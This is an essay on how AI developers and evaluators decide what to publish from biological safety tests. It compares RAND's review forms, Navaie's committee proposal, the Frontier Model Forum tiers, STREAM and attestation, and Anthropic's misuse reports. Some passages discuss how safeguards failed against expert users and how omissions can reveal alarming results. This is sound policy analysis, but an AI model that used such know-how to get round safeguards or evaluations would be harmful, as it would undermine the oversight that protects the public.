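When a test produces a hazardous result, the organisation has to decide how much of it to include in the report. The researchers understand the finding best, but they usually want to publish it. Their managers may worry more about embarrassment than about helping attackers, and outside experts may need time to work out what is new. A sensible procedure draws on all three groups, so the organisation mainly has to choose who has the final say, what they must record and whether anyone can challenge the decision.

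Atanda and colleagues' working paper is mainly about a procedure for deciding whether to release a finding, though it overstates what al-Qaeda got from scientific journals. They wrote it for the Meselson Center, the part of RAND that studies biological threats and emerging technologies. US government rules on dangerous biological research apply to federally funded work and concentrate on listed pathogens. The center also studies subjects such as AI in biology, so it needed a way to judge findings that those rules don't cover. The paper dates from October 2025, and no journal has peer-reviewed it.

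### Two forms, each completed twice

The lead researcher fills in two forms, and the organisation's leaders review them and decide what to do with the finding. If a hazard looks unusually new, severe or hard to judge, the leaders can convene an independent review entity, a panel of experts from inside and outside the organisation whose role is only advisory.

The researcher sends the first form to the leaders with the project proposal. It has ten questions and usually takes under half an hour. The first question is whether the project is likely to uncover a new kind of information hazard, produce a new example of a known kind or make an existing hazard worse. A researcher who answers "no" can skip the detailed questions if the leaders agree. One who answers "yes" or "maybe" describes the information, the harm it could do, who might use it and how severe the result would be, then proposes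 ways to reduce the risk and a plan for sharing the results. The researcher also lists the information's benefits, including those unrelated to the hazard that people would lose if the organisation restricted the information.

The second form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. The researcher completes it within eight weeks of the project's start and no later than its midpoint. By then the team has a better idea of what the project will produce, but can still change most of the work. At the end of the project, before quality checks and publication, the researcher repeats both forms. The leaders compare the new answers with the old and look for unexpected hazards.

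For tests of AI models the last round matters most, because the main result of an uplift study doesn't exist until the study is over. The earlier rounds are still worth doing because they come when the team can switch to a harmless proxy or decide not to keep certain transcripts. By the end, the team can only choose what to do with a hazard it already has. All of this takes a lead researcher less than three hours, which is very little compared with the work of a serious evaluation.

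The first question is probably the weakest point. A researcher who hasn't noticed a hazard will answer "no", and one who has may be tempted to, since "yes" means more work and possibly a restricted paper. The leaders can disagree, but they see the project mainly through documents the same researcher wrote. An organisation could reduce this problem with little effort by having a second person answer the first question independently.

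### From scores to a decision

Four questions on the second form concern the likelihood of harm, on a scale from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"). Another four scores, from 1 ("negligible impact") to 5 ("catastrophic impact"), concern the consequences. The organisation averages each set of four, converts the averages into "anchored" scores, and looks up the pair of scores in a five-by-five grid. (The paper doesn't define "anchored" and leaves the conversion to separate scoring forms. Its readers can follow the last step of the calculation but not the one before it.)

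The grid puts each project in one of four risk groups.

| Risk group | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Low | Goes ahead with the research and takes no further action |
| Intermediate | Goes ahead, but publishes the results without hazardous information such as the methodology or sensitive datasets |
| High | Goes ahead, but shares the results only with selected people who need to know |
| Critical | Does not do the research |

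In the paper's worked example, a hypothetical study has an anchored likelihood score of 3 and an anchored consequence score of 2. These scores put it in the intermediate group, so the researchers would publish their results without the methodology or the sensitive data.

An AI evaluator who applied that advice literally would withhold too much. In a biology paper, "methodology" mostly means laboratory procedure, but in an uplift study it also includes harmless details such as the number of participants and the model's settings. An evaluator with an intermediate score could withhold the task instructions and answer key and publish the full study design.

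The critical outcome is hard to apply in time, because leaders can decline to do the research only before it happens, when they know least about what it will find. If a critical hazard first turns up in the final assessment, they can do little except keep the result to themselves or treat it as high-risk. Sharing the result with selected people also carries risk. One expert whom the RAND team consulted warned that it is very difficult to control information after giving it to a government, even on a need-to-know basis.

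The leaders don't have to follow the grid. Atanda and colleagues describe the risk group as the main consideration but not the only one, and the actions in the table as a starting point.

### Why the scores can mislead

Atanda and colleagues concede that a grid like theirs works badly for unlikely catastrophes. A chance of 0.01% and a chance of 1% both fall in the lowest likelihood band. If the event would kill ten million people, the expected numbers of deaths are

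$$0.0001 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000$$

$$0.01 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 100{,}000$$

The second figure is a hundred times the first, but leaders who look only at the grid will treat the two cases alike. The lowest band is also wider than this example suggests. It runs up to 20% because RAND merged the bottom two of the seven ranges that US intelligence agencies use to express probability. At 20%, the expected number of deaths would be two million.

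Unlikely catastrophes can end up in the intermediate group, along with the worked example, which has a moderate chance of fairly limited harm. For the catastrophes, Atanda and colleagues recommend estimating the expected losses directly and comparing them with those from other unlikely but grave events. That is good advice, though nobody can reliably tell a 0.01% chance from a 1% chance for a kind of attack that has never happened. The estimate is most useful for showing leaders how much their decision depends on a probability they don't know.

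Averaging causes a different problem. Four likelihood scores of 3 average 3, and so do two 1s and two 5s. If an attack needs four things to go right, a single 1 should greatly lower the overall likelihood, but if any one of the four would be enough, a single 5 should greatly raise it. The average is wrong in both cases, so leaders also need to look at the individual scores.

The consequence score depends on the form's questions about matters such as export controls, early detection of misuse and whether investigators could trace misuse to the people responsible. Atanda and colleagues accept that these questions may be beyond a research team's expertise, and allow "I don't know" as an answer. The leaders are then supposed to examine the questions more closely, but a language model expert who runs an evaluation group may know no more about export controls than the staff do.

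Benefits don't affect the grid. Two findings with the same scores will get the same initial recommendation, even if one would let developers fix a widely used model and the other would help no defender. The leaders are meant to correct for this in a broader analysis of risks and benefits, for which the paper gives no scoring method. The lack of a method is defensible, because a number for benefits might only add false precision, but it makes the final decision depend on the leaders' judgement much more than you would expect from the five scoring steps. The RAND team tried out its questions in a tabletop exercise and on some of RAND's own projects, but doesn't report whether two sets of leaders with the same completed forms would reach the same decision.

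### Letting outsiders challenge a restriction

RAND's decisions stay inside the center, and an outsider who thinks the center has withheld too much has no way to appeal. Atanda and colleagues suggest that institutions log their decisions and consider publishing anonymised summaries or statistics.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a more open procedure for AI safety research. Navaie accepts that researchers should withhold some material but worries that, without rules, this exception will become "a cover for selective opacity". Navaie's small pilot study gives the worry some support. None of the ten AI alignment papers in it cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Ten papers read by one person are weak evidence, but if outsiders rarely check even published work, they are unlikely to notice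 when researchers withhold something for a bad reason.

Under Navaie's procedure, each restriction must be approved by a committee that includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert on the subject. A company can use its own safety team instead of the outside expert if the knowledge needed is proprietary, but it still needs a named external reviewer if the researchers claim their work reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. If someone will use the research to justify deploying a model or to make a governance decision, the committee must be a standing body that keeps minutes, like the ethics boards that review experiments on people.

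The members have to put five things in writing:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk
- which of four levels of disclosure applies, from full publication to delayed release
- a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction

They sign this document, and their names go into a public log with the level of disclosure, the review date and the categories of material withheld. The log omits the hazardous content itself. Others can then object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough or that the restriction has outlasted its review date. An objection leads to a second review by a new committee, and at least half of its members must have taken no part in the first review.

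| | RAND's Meselson Center | Navaie's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The organisation's leaders | A committee of the lead researcher and independent reviewers |
| Role of outside experts | Advise if the leaders convene a panel | Normally sit on the committee |
| Written reasons | Forms and scores, which stay internal | Five signed points, with a short public entry |
| Appeal | None | Second review by a partly or wholly new committee |
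| Later review | The team repeats its assessment at the end of the project | Every restriction has a review date or condition |
| Incomplete case for withholding | The leaders use their judgement | The committee has a reason to refuse the restriction |

The last row shows the largest difference. Navaie puts the burden of proof on people who want to withhold something, which guards well against secrecy without good reason. This rule is riskier when a team is short of time, because an incomplete form is little evidence of how dangerous the finding is, and nobody can reverse a release. Automatically restricting the finding for a short time while the committee finishes its work would remove most of that risk.

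Another limit of Navaie's appeals is that outsiders can challenge a restriction but not a planned publication. Someone who thinks a paper is too dangerous to publish will usually learn about it only after it has appeared. RAND's leaders review every project before publication, so they have a better chance of catching such a paper in time.

People who appeal against a restriction haven't seen the withheld material. They can point out an expired review date or a conflict of interest, but they can't easily show that the committee misjudged the threat. Catching that kind of error depends more on the new members of the second committee than on the appellant's arguments. An entry in the public log that lists only "transcripts" as withheld reveals little, but one that includes the type of attack could show people where to look. Navaie wants members' names in the log to put their reputations at stake,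 but publishing them would also let a thief know whose computers may hold the restricted material.

The two procedures mostly address different mistakes, so an organisation could use RAND's forms to find hazards early and Navaie's committee to handle the few projects for which the leaders want to withhold something. Neither procedure has much of a track record yet.

### The bird flu papers

The best-known precedent is the review of the two papers about H5N1 bird flu. In 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to assess the papers before journals published them. The board first advised the researchers to publish their general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments, which is close to RAND's intermediate outcome. In March 2012 the board reversed its advice, and both papers came out within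 months.

Part of the reason is that the researchers had revised the papers, and the board concluded that the new versions would not immediately enable misuse. It also had new evidence that the details could help health agencies watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. And it was concerned about international cooperation on influenza, which depends on countries sharing information freely.

The board was judging different drafts with different evidence, so the reversal doesn't show that its first recommendation was a mistake. Because publication can't be undone, it makes sense to restrict first and reconsider soon when a decision is close. This delays defenders. A few months is usually tolerable, but the delay could be harmful if a related outbreak began in the meantime. The case also suggests that reviewers should ask for clarifications before they give advice, since some of the disagreement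 may be about what a draft means.

Researchers who face a similar problem now can't expect the same help. Snyder and colleagues (2025), cited by Atanda and colleagues, argue that the government intended the board to be on call for difficult experiments. But the government and researchers have rarely consulted it, and it has offered no such support since the H5N1 controversy. Snyder and colleagues want an independent authority that would give routine technical help, let people report incidents without fear of punishment, and reserve tougher measures for serious cases. An equivalent for AI evaluations would be most useful to small groups, which may have nobody on staff who can judge a biological finding.

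### Caution or openness by default

Most sensitive details never reach a committee. Researchers decide for themselves what to mention in a meeting, an email or a first draft, and they tend to follow the default they learned in their field. Experts disagree about what that default should be. In *Anonymous answers*, published by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, 11 biosecurity experts, including government policymakers, funders and researchers, explain how they handle hazardous information. 80,000 Hours picked people it considered trustworthy and established, so the balance of their answers is not a reliable guide to opinion in the field.

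The most cautious of the 11 experts argues that just knowing something is possible can be the most dangerous part. In the early 1940s, governments kept secret both the design of an atomic bomb and the fact that one was possible. This expert therefore limits what the public hears about threat models, examples and even some broad categories of risk, and shares only what is needed to reach people who can act.

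Bakerlee and Alexanian add that it may take a long time for someone else to publish an idea, in reply to the common argument that it will come out anyway. Darwin worked out natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, although the idea seemed obvious to other biologists once they had heard it. They also doubt that defenders usually need to know about specific threats. Better indoor air, protective equipment and adaptable vaccines work against many pathogens, so learning about one more is unlikely to change anyone's plans. Sharing a finding with only a small group of trusted colleagues can still be unsafe, because it is hard to tell who is trustworthy. Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow from inside the CIA, had passed the agency's vetting.

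The point about broad defences is the strongest of these, because if it is right, secrecy barely hinders defenders. It is weaker for AI models, whose developers can often fix a particular weakness once they hear about it. Bakerlee and Alexanian largely accept this, and considered the AI red-teaming work they had seen by March 2024 fairly responsible. Such work can lead directly to better safeguards, and it had mostly examined whether models make known methods easier to use, rather than looking for new ones.

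Four of the 80,000 Hours experts argue for wider sharing, and their best reason is that secrecy keeps mistakes from being found. One says that excessive care currently causes much bigger problems than carelessness. According to this expert, a few people in the field have gained a great deal of influence because they know things that others don't, but they have made too many errors on other subjects, where the expert could check their reasoning, to deserve that much trust. Their secret threat models probably contain serious errors too, but nobody outside the group can find them. Another expert was surprised, on entering the field, that colleagues wouldn't even explain the problem they wanted to solve.

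A third expert gives an example of secrecy hindering a specific defence. Companies that make synthetic DNA have to judge whether a customer's order could be part of a weapon. According to the expert, the government tells them about only some of the sequences it believes may be dangerous, because the full list would be an information hazard. The companies may therefore not recognise a dangerous order. This example is more persuasive than a general appeal to openness because the expert identifies who needs the information and what they would do with it. The argument also doesn't require anyone to publish the list.

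The same expert thinks that honest accounts of how hard an attack would be are safer than frightening stories. A story about someone building a terrible weapon in a garage in two months could inspire an attacker. The reality would deter most people, because the work takes years, costs a lot and probably ends in arrest. This fits Zawahiri's message, since the claim that the weapons were simple to make caught his attention. Evaluators can mention cost, time and the chance of getting caught without listing the technical obstacles, since such a list would help a capable attacker.

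Secrecy also makes it harder to get public money. If advocates wanted governments to buy $500 respirators for 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people, the bill would be $40 billion. A finance minister would reasonably ask what threat justifies the expense and why cheaper masks wouldn't do. An adviser who can't answer is unlikely to get the money, and may seem to be hiding a weak argument. One expert similarly favours publicising vulnerabilities because they rarely go away on their own and governments can't deal with problems they haven't heard about.

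Experts who favour caution and those who favour openness disagree less than their general statements suggest. The most cautious expert is willing to brief selected audiences, and several of those who want more openness distinguish between a conversation with specialists and a press release. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how capable attackers are and how hard they try. One expert says a lot of the concern is overblown if people with bad intentions mostly don't try very hard, but admits to having no good numbers. If capable people are looking for ideas, even a small leak could matter a great deal.

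Until there is better evidence about attackers, researchers can reasonably use different defaults for different material. Caution makes most sense for new methods and technical detail. Openness is the better starting point for the reasoning behind a policy or the design of a study, because keeping these secret usually prevents little harm and makes errors harder to find.

### Helping people judge what is safe to discuss

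An organisation can also become more cautious without anyone deciding that it should. People who are unsure which topics are hazardous avoid any that might be. Newcomers copy them, and after a while safe topics seem forbidden. Senior colleagues can't easily correct this, because explaining why one topic is safe may mean discussing another that isn't.

A written manual is the easiest remedy. Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance includes a list of topics that they and some experienced colleagues consider generally safe, so that newcomers don't have to guess. It also covers conversations that drift towards something hazardous. Anyone can interrupt and say so, but if objecting would draw attention to the hazard, it may be better to change the subject quietly and talk to the person later.

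A manual can't cover every case, so researchers could also have an experienced person to ask, for example, whether a topic is suitable for a particular meeting. This only works if that person has time to reply and people leave hazardous details out of their messages. Bakerlee and Alexanian, who offer such help themselves, ask people to leave the details out and arrange a more secure conversation if necessary. A private online forum with vetted members would allow fuller discussion and let newcomers see how experts reason. But it would also collect sensitive ideas in one place, and one badly chosen member could read them all.

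Before sharing information, one of the 80,000 Hours experts asks whether sharing it is necessary to get something done, whether the recipient can do it, and whether the recipient will be discreet. If any answer is no, the expert thinks hard about whether to share it and often consults trusted colleagues first, which also protects against the unilateralist's curse.

These habits are less helpful to a researcher who has found something serious and doesn't know whom to tell. Another expert, who works in government, explains that a contractor who discovers a new vulnerability on a government project has a classification guide to follow, and the discovery may automatically be secret. Academics have no equivalent, and the expert wants guidelines that would let them use such a finding responsibly and disclose it to people who could fix the problem.

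## What developers publish and what they share only with trusted parties

AI developers have drafted guidelines for sharing information from their own biological safety tests. The Frontier Model Forum consulted experts and its member companies, then sorted this information into three tiers according to who should see it. The guidelines are voluntary, and the Forum calls them preliminary.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

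| Tier | Who receives it | What normally belongs there | What may move, depending on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, field of biology, outline of methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings, limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
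| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key suppliers | Complete threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, ways of enhancing the model | Threat models, interpretation, ways of enhancing the model |
| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, the evaluator or a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private question sets | Specific weaknesses |

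The Forum wants information to reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this won't create a hazard. Navaie's procedure instead puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold something. The Forum's public tier still includes a fair amount of information. A developer who followed it would tell readers how experienced the participants were, how well people did on the same test and what the study's weaknesses were. For a benchmark, the developer would also publish an example question, with details such as the name of a virus removed.

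Even trusted parties may not see everything in the middle tier. The Forum would keep the complete threat model mostly private if the threat could do enormous harm, and it would keep the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or restrict them further. Yet it helped fund Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which published its methods. The trial used harmless materials, which probably made those methods much safer to describe. An evaluator who develops a good proxy task may therefore be able to publish material that would otherwise belong in a more restricted tier.

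Of the 18 kinds of information on the Forum's list, eight can change tier depending on the test results. One of these is the model's name, on which the Forum's advice is inconsistent. It recommends naming any model that is already publicly available, even if this adds to the hazard, because outside security experts can then help to fix the problem. But it also recommends against naming a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A publicly available model with such a weakness falls under both recommendations. Naming it is easier to justify if the developer can still change the model than if people have already downloaded copies.

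### Weaknesses and elicitation methods

The Forum suggests sharing the details of a specific weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months, though a developer may withhold them for longer. A fixed date is still useful because it puts pressure on the developer to act. That pressure achieves little for a downloadable model, because nobody can recall the model and people will still be able to exploit the weakness when the period ends. In that case, the deadline should probably prompt a review of whether to release the details instead of an automatic release.

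The experts disagreed about whether developers should publish elicitation methods, which evaluators use to draw out a model's full ability, for example by giving it extra tools or training it further. Many wanted them published, but the Forum found too little agreement to put them in the public tier, because the same methods could help someone misuse a model.

The disagreement affects how far readers can trust a reassuring result. If a model scores 30% on a test of dangerous knowledge, the score is much more reassuring when skilled people spent 500 hours trying to raise it than when they spent five. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers could publish the hours they spent and the general approach, such as letting the model use tools. An attacker would learn very little from these details, but they would help readers identify the weakest tests. They can't fully replace the methods,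 since 500 hours of unimaginative work may achieve less than a week of good work.

### How an omission can give away a result

Some of the experts also want how much a developer discloses to depend on what it claims. They think a developer who claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability should publish more than usual, because outsiders need to be able to check the claim and details of a test that the model failed are less useful to an attacker. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall level of risk.

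Both recommendations are sensible, but following both makes the amount of detail a clue. Suppose a developer gives two models the same 50 questions.

- Model A answers five correctly. The developer publishes the score, an example question and an outline of the threat model.
- Model B answers 45 correctly. The developer publishes a paragraph saying that it tested the model and has added safeguards.

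Anyone who has seen the first report can guess what happened in the second test. How confident they should be depends on how often developers leave things out for other reasons. Suppose that 20 of every 100 tests have an alarming result, and that developers never print an example question after an alarming result. If they always print one after a reassuring result, a missing example proves that the result was alarming. If they also omit it from 30% of the reassuring reports, because of a deadline or a commercial secret, there will be 24 reassuring reports without an example as well as the 20 alarming ones. The chance that a report without an example hides an alarming result is then

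$$\frac{20}{20 + 24} \approx 45\%$$

That is more than double the 20% a reader would have assumed before opening the report. It also means readers who assume the worst will be wrong more than half the time, which is unfair to developers with nothing alarming to hide.

If a developer publishes the overall level of risk, as the Forum recommends, readers already know that the result was alarming. A gap in the published details then does harm only if it reveals something more specific. For example, if a report covers three areas of biology but prints examples for only two, an attacker has a good idea which area to explore.

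One remedy is to settle the format of the report before anyone knows the results. In the example, the developer would commit to publishing the number of questions, the score, a human comparison and one question that a reviewer had already judged safe. Readers would still learn that Model B answered 45 questions correctly, but both reports would omit the same kinds of detail, so readers could infer nothing more from the omissions.

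This works well for facts that are safe to publish whatever the result, such as the number of participants, but less well for the model's answers. A developer can print a wrong answer to a hazardous question but perhaps not a right one, so a format that includes answers may turn out to be unsafe. Leaving them out loses useful detail whenever the model answers wrongly. Printing the answer to a harmless question instead avoids this problem, but readers can't tell whether the example is typical.

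A developer also needs to be able to depart from the format when a test reveals an unexpected danger, but each departure will draw attention. It could hide the real departures by withholding the same item from half of its reassuring reports, chosen at random. With the numbers above and no other omissions, the chance that a report missing the item contains an alarming result would be 20 in 60, or about 33%. Readers would lose half of the harmless examples, which seems too great a loss unless the item is very revealing.

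Outsiders also have to know that the developer chose the format before testing started. The developer could easily prove this by publishing an empty template beforehand.

### STREAM and outside attestation

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report benchmark results on chemical and biological risks, with 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society before proposing it.

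| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | The threat model, the score that would rule a capability in or out, an example question with the model's response |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, where the marking criteria came from, how far human graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, the methods used to raise its score |
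| The model's performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, results under other conditions |
| Comparison | 5 | Who the human participants were and how they did, or why there weren't any |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have disproved it, how long the developer had to interpret the results before release |

Some criteria are alternatives, so a test with one kind of grader has to meet 23 criteria if people also took it, or 22 if they didn't.

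Much of this is ordinary scientific practice, and most of it would be useless to an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard because model reports often omit such details. Some developers compare a model with an average person without saying how much expertise that person had. Others report scores only for a model with its safeguards on, which can hide what the model can do without them. Developers also adapt published benchmarks, sometimes for good reasons. OpenAI changed one from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, which made the test harder and more realistic but meant the scores could no longer be compared with those of others.

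The standard includes the elicitation methods that the Forum would keep within trusted networks. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to omit sensitive details from the public report, provided the developers show those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute. That party writes a statement about the withheld material, called an attestation, and the developer prints it in the report.

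Suppose a developer withholds 200 questions and tells the public that they test practical laboratory skills. A biologist who reads all 200 can confirm that description and check whether the published example is typical, whether the answer key is right, and whether the developer has withheld anything harmless. If she also sees the transcripts, she can check that the score is correct. The public can learn what she finds without seeing the questions.

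An outside assessor can't tell from the file whether the developer ran another test and left it out. An assessor inside the company would have a better chance of finding out. The outside assessor also can't easily judge whether the evaluators got the best performance out of the model unless she can test it herself. McCaslin and colleagues emphasise that their standard covers the quality of reporting, so a poor test can meet every criterion.

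McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated both its emissions data and its testing. A reviewer who compared the company's public claims with its own data could have found that they matched. Someone independent has to repeat at least part of the test to catch that kind of deception.

A useful attestation names the reviewers and explains what they saw, how long they had, who paid them and what they could not establish. One that says only "We reviewed the evidence and found it satisfactory" is almost worthless. Because the developer prints the attestation in its own report, it could press for softer wording or leave out an unfavourable attestation. Naming the reviewers before the test and allowing them to publish separately would make this much harder.

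Finding an independent reviewer may be difficult, because the field is small. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop in which 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of AI. One conclusion was that no organisation should provide services to a developer and later audit it. The paper also proposes further research on assigning reviewers at random. SecureBio, for example, wrote the virology test that many developers use, and two of its staff helped to write STREAM. It is among the organisations best qualified to judge withheld virology questions, but another organisation should review any questions that SecureBio wrote.

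Attestations can also recreate the signalling problem. If developers request one only after an alarming result, readers can infer such a result whenever they see an attestation. Developers can avoid this by deciding before the test which items will go to the reviewer, and sending them whatever the result.

### What model reports have included

Ho and Berg compared what eight developers had published about biological tests by June 2025. The table covers three of them. The comparison predates all three companies' current flagship models, so it is a better guide to how much practice can vary than to what each company does now.

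| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological tests reported | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Share that were automatically graded benchmarks | About 40% | About 50% | About 80% |
| Clear danger thresholds for individual tests | For some | No | No |
| Text-based uplift trial of that model | Yes | None reported | None reported |

Meta said it had tested Llama 4 but gave almost no details. Ho and Berg found no statement from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek about whether they had run such tests.

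Developers' reporting has not improved steadily. Anthropic devoted a few paragraphs to biological tests when it released Claude 3 and more than ten pages about 15 months later, but OpenAI's section on o3 and o4-mini was much shorter than those for earlier models.

Ho and Berg mainly object that nobody outside a company can interpret a test whose content and scoring are secret. Public benchmarks usually have sample questions that outsiders can examine. For most other tests, outsiders could do little more than take the developer's word. Ho and Berg see this as a problem of incentives, because a company that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay or restrict a product.

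They give an example from Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic gave the average score of people who had only the internet as 25%, and set a fivefold improvement as one threshold for significant additional risk. Taken literally, that requires a score of

$$5 \times 25\% = 125\%$$

This makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic didn't state the range. A second threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, doesn't show whether they can. Ho and Berg guess that it means the improvement as a share of the higher score, which would be (125 − 25) / 125 = 0.8, so the two thresholds may be equivalent. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the marking scheme, which could have listed what a successful plan needs, but it could have explained the scale in one sentence without helping an attacker.

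Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is probably justified, and that the right amount depends on whom the tests are for. A company's managers can act on a test that the public never sees. This is a good defense of secrecy when the company uses the result to restrict itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, but a much weaker one when a company uses secret tests to assure everyone else that a model is safe.

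Ho and Berg suggest that people might reasonably trust independent evaluators more than developers, but independent evaluators had published tests less often and may not get access to a new model before its release. Some also withheld the names of the models they tested. In 2024, for example, the British government's AI institute published results for five models without identifying them, so readers couldn't connect the results with any product.

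Anthropic's more recent reports show that a developer can disclose an alarming result without describing any method. Anthropic published its judgement that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Publishing these judgements warns governments and other developers, and the stated uncertainty about the threshold is at least as useful as the conclusion that the model had not crossed it.

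Anthropic similarly concluded that Claude Opus 5 could help with known types of weapon but had not reached the threshold for novel ones. The company judged the risk to be no higher than with Mythos 5. A comparison like this is easy to publish safely, but any error in the assessment of the earlier model will carry over to the assessment of the later one.

Anthropic describes the threats in a separate Risk Report. According to the report's contents list, the threat model for known chemical and biological weapons takes up about two pages of a longer chapter that also covers the models' capabilities and the company's safeguards. Two pages are enough to name the kind of attacker and the kind of help that would matter. A complete threat model, with each step and obstacle, would presumably need far more, and the Forum would share it only with trusted parties.

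All of these documents would be easier to judge if developers said what they had redacted. When a developer explains that it left out the marking scheme because the scheme is hazardous, readers know that somebody considered the matter. If a gap is unexplained, they can't rule out carelessness.

### Anthropic's account of real misuse

Developers also learn about risks by watching how people use their products. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which includes five cases of biological research that the company considered worrying. Anthropic believes that no private company had previously published evidence that its platform may have been used to develop biological weapons.

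The users were working scientists who had got round Anthropic's ban on access from certain countries. Anthropic did not claim that any of them meant harm, and said that naming them or their laboratories could endanger them. It described their requests to Claude in general terms, for example as drafting a grant application or analysing data. It also reported which class of model they used, whether its safeguards worked and how much help they got.

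That is enough to support several conclusions about the safeguards, which a reader can follow without knowing anything about the experiments. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but safeguards on the stronger models limited the work to the weakest ones. Anthropic estimated that the help was limited and mostly clerical. In another, a user drafted an entire grant application in about an hour with the much stronger Claude Opus 5. In the last two cases, the safeguards barely interfered, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. Anthropic concludes that filters can't separate good from bad uses of advanced biology capabilities, and that it should offer them only to users it has checked.

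Anthropic was less careful than it claimed. It says it withheld the specific biological agents, yet it names some of the viruses in the case descriptions. It may have meant only the exact strains, but a reviewer who compared the claim with the text should have noticed the discrepancy. The names add little technical help, since scientists already study these viruses openly. But readers can learn from them which viruses interest laboratories with links to governments, and that could attract attention.

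Anthropic publishes far more detail about some other kinds of misuse than about the biological cases. For a network of fake dating apps, it lists internet addresses and app names that others can block, and it sent further details privately to Apple and Google. It published no such list for the biological cases, probably because there is little that an ordinary reader could block. Anthropic did share findings from the first case with governments and with other AI companies whose models the same users had reached.

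The omissions make the cases hard to assess. The National (2026) quotes a user of the social network X who complained that "Anthropic says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is partly fair, because outsiders can't check whether the research was as worrying as Anthropic thought, or whether another biologist would have called it routine. They also can't tell how common such cases are, because Anthropic chose the five for being notable. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. But publishing the transcripts would expose the scientists and their methods. A short attestation from one of the governments that received the evidence would answer much of the complaint.

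Vague accounts are also easier to overstate. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes the cases as "several potential plots", although it adds that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, summarises all five as requests for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins, but at least one project was explicitly about weakening a virus, and another's stated goal was to develop painkillers and other medicines. Anthropic could have reduced the confusion with a table showing, for each case, the stated purpose, the reason for concern and its confidence.

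### Policy claims that rest on withheld evidence

Secret evidence is more controversial when people use it to argue for laws. *Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 blog post, examines a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly, partly because of biological weapons. The blogger checked every source on biology that the paper cited and concluded that none provided good evidence for restricting open models.

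According to the post, the best evidence came from Anthropic. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and the company concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small but growing fast, and might become a real danger within two or three years. Anthropic did not explain what "small" meant, how confident it was, or whether the experts had spent a similar time searching for the same information online. The policy paper also cited congressional testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which described the same research, so readers could easily have counted it as a second piece of evidence.

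The post argues that much of the remaining evidence came from a single experiment with no comparison group. To justify a restriction, a study would have to show that a lack of information is what stops attackers and that people can't easily get the same information elsewhere, which was Chemjobber's point about libraries.

Defenders of the research replied that biosecurity experts often base their views partly on evidence they think is too dangerous to share, so judging them only by what they publish makes their reasoning look worse than it is. They also pointed out that the policy paper was about future models and did not claim that existing ones were already too risky. One defender conceded that if an expert misreads a secret example, outsiders can't correct the mistake.

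The blogger answered that anyone who wants a law based on secret evidence has to meet a higher standard than usual. They should explain their public reasoning very clearly, say what would prove them wrong, and pay trusted critics to examine the secret evidence. A defender objected that governments already pass laws on nuclear secrets and spying because of evidence the public can't see. That is true, but officials can usually examine that evidence themselves, while a legislator who relies on a company's blog post hasn't seen the evidence behind it.

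Concern about hazards can justify withholding the questions and answers from Anthropic's 150 hours of testing, but not the lack of a comparison group, because adding one doesn't make an experiment more dangerous to describe. Hong and colleagues' later trial included a comparison group.

By Anthropic's own account, its forecast has proved reasonably accurate, since the company added stricter protections in 2025 and reported the more serious finding about Mythos 5 in 2026. Both judgements rest largely on evidence that Anthropic holds, so they do little to answer the original complaint. But the institutions involved have moved towards answering it. Two researchers who co-wrote STREAM work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and attestation would let critics learn what a qualified outsider concluded from the secret evidence.

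### Sharing the structure of a risk model

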